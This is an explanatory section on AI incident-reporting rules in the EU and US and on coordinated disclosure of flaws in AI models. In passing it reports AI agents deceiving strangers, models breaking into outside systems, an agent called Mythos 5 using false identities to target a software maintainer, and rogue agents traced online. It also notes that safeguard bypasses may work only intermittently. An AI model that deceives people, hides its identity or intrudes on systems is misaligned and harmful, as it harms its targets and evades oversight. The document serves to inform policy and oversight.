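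### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The institute and the companies largely chose for themselves what to tell the public and when. The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability and standards of disclosure. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents to officials, though not necessarily to the public.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Position in December 2026 |
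|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed the safety chapter | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | In use; voluntary |
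| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Much the same incidents as in California | The state, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

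The EU deadlines are for a first report, which can be brief. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Act separately requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules.

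California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

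The July incident probably meets none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, and the agents deceived strangers rather than the company that made them. Even Anthropic's incidents, in which models did break into outside systems, seem not to meet them. The EU Code fits better because it lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days, though it is less clear whether a failed attempt counts.

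All four rules apply to developers, so the institute, as a government tester, would not have to report under any of them. Britain has no equivalent law, although the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants mandatory incident reporting. The Paris Call promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadline for them.

The fixed deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident or of its model's part in it. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January but was not discovered until August, so even a five-day deadline would have expired seven months after the event. A short deadline helps little unless the developer must also keep records and search them.

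In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace many of them. The order cannot itself repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so developers that rely on the state deadlines have reason to keep checking for either.

### Reporting a flaw from outside

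People outside a company often find a flaw before it causes an incident. Software security has an established process for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker confirms and repairs it, and then one or both of them publish the details. Many finders set a deadline of about 90 days so that the maker cannot ignore them. A public catalogue gives each known flaw a number so that users can check whether they need the repair.

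This works well for the ordinary software around a model. If a customer finds that the login page for the shop's chatbot exposes other people's orders, the shop can confirm the fault, fix the page and show that the fix works. AI companies have security contacts for such reports, and some pay rewards. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also each offered up to $25,000 for a single method that could get past their safeguards on a whole set of biology questions.

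A way around a model's safeguards is harder to handle than an ordinary software flaw. It may work on only one attempt in twenty, so a company that tries it once could wrongly dismiss the report. A useful report therefore gives the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes. The company may also block one wording and leave similar ones open. If those still work when a 90-day disclosure deadline passes, the finder has to choose between keeping quiet about the flaw and publishing something that attackers can use.

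The same attack method may also work on several companies' models, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about such weaknesses with one another, but that information doesn't reach every developer. A fix also doesn't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Some faults are not security flaws. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to one group of patients can do real harm, but a security team may treat the report as outside its remit, leaving the person who found the fault with little more than a feedback button. *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), by the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far the methods of software security can be adapted for AI. Adapting them would require at least a broader definition of a flaw and more flexible rules on publication.

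The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had no way of knowing that a government institute was running the agent, because it had hidden behind false identities. Someone in that position can complain to the platform, which may recognise a pattern across many accounts but can't see the agent's records. In September 2026 the research group Transluce reported traces of early rogue agents on a public website-scanning service, a case that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. Outsiders can evidently find such activity, but they still need the organisation running the agents to identify itself.
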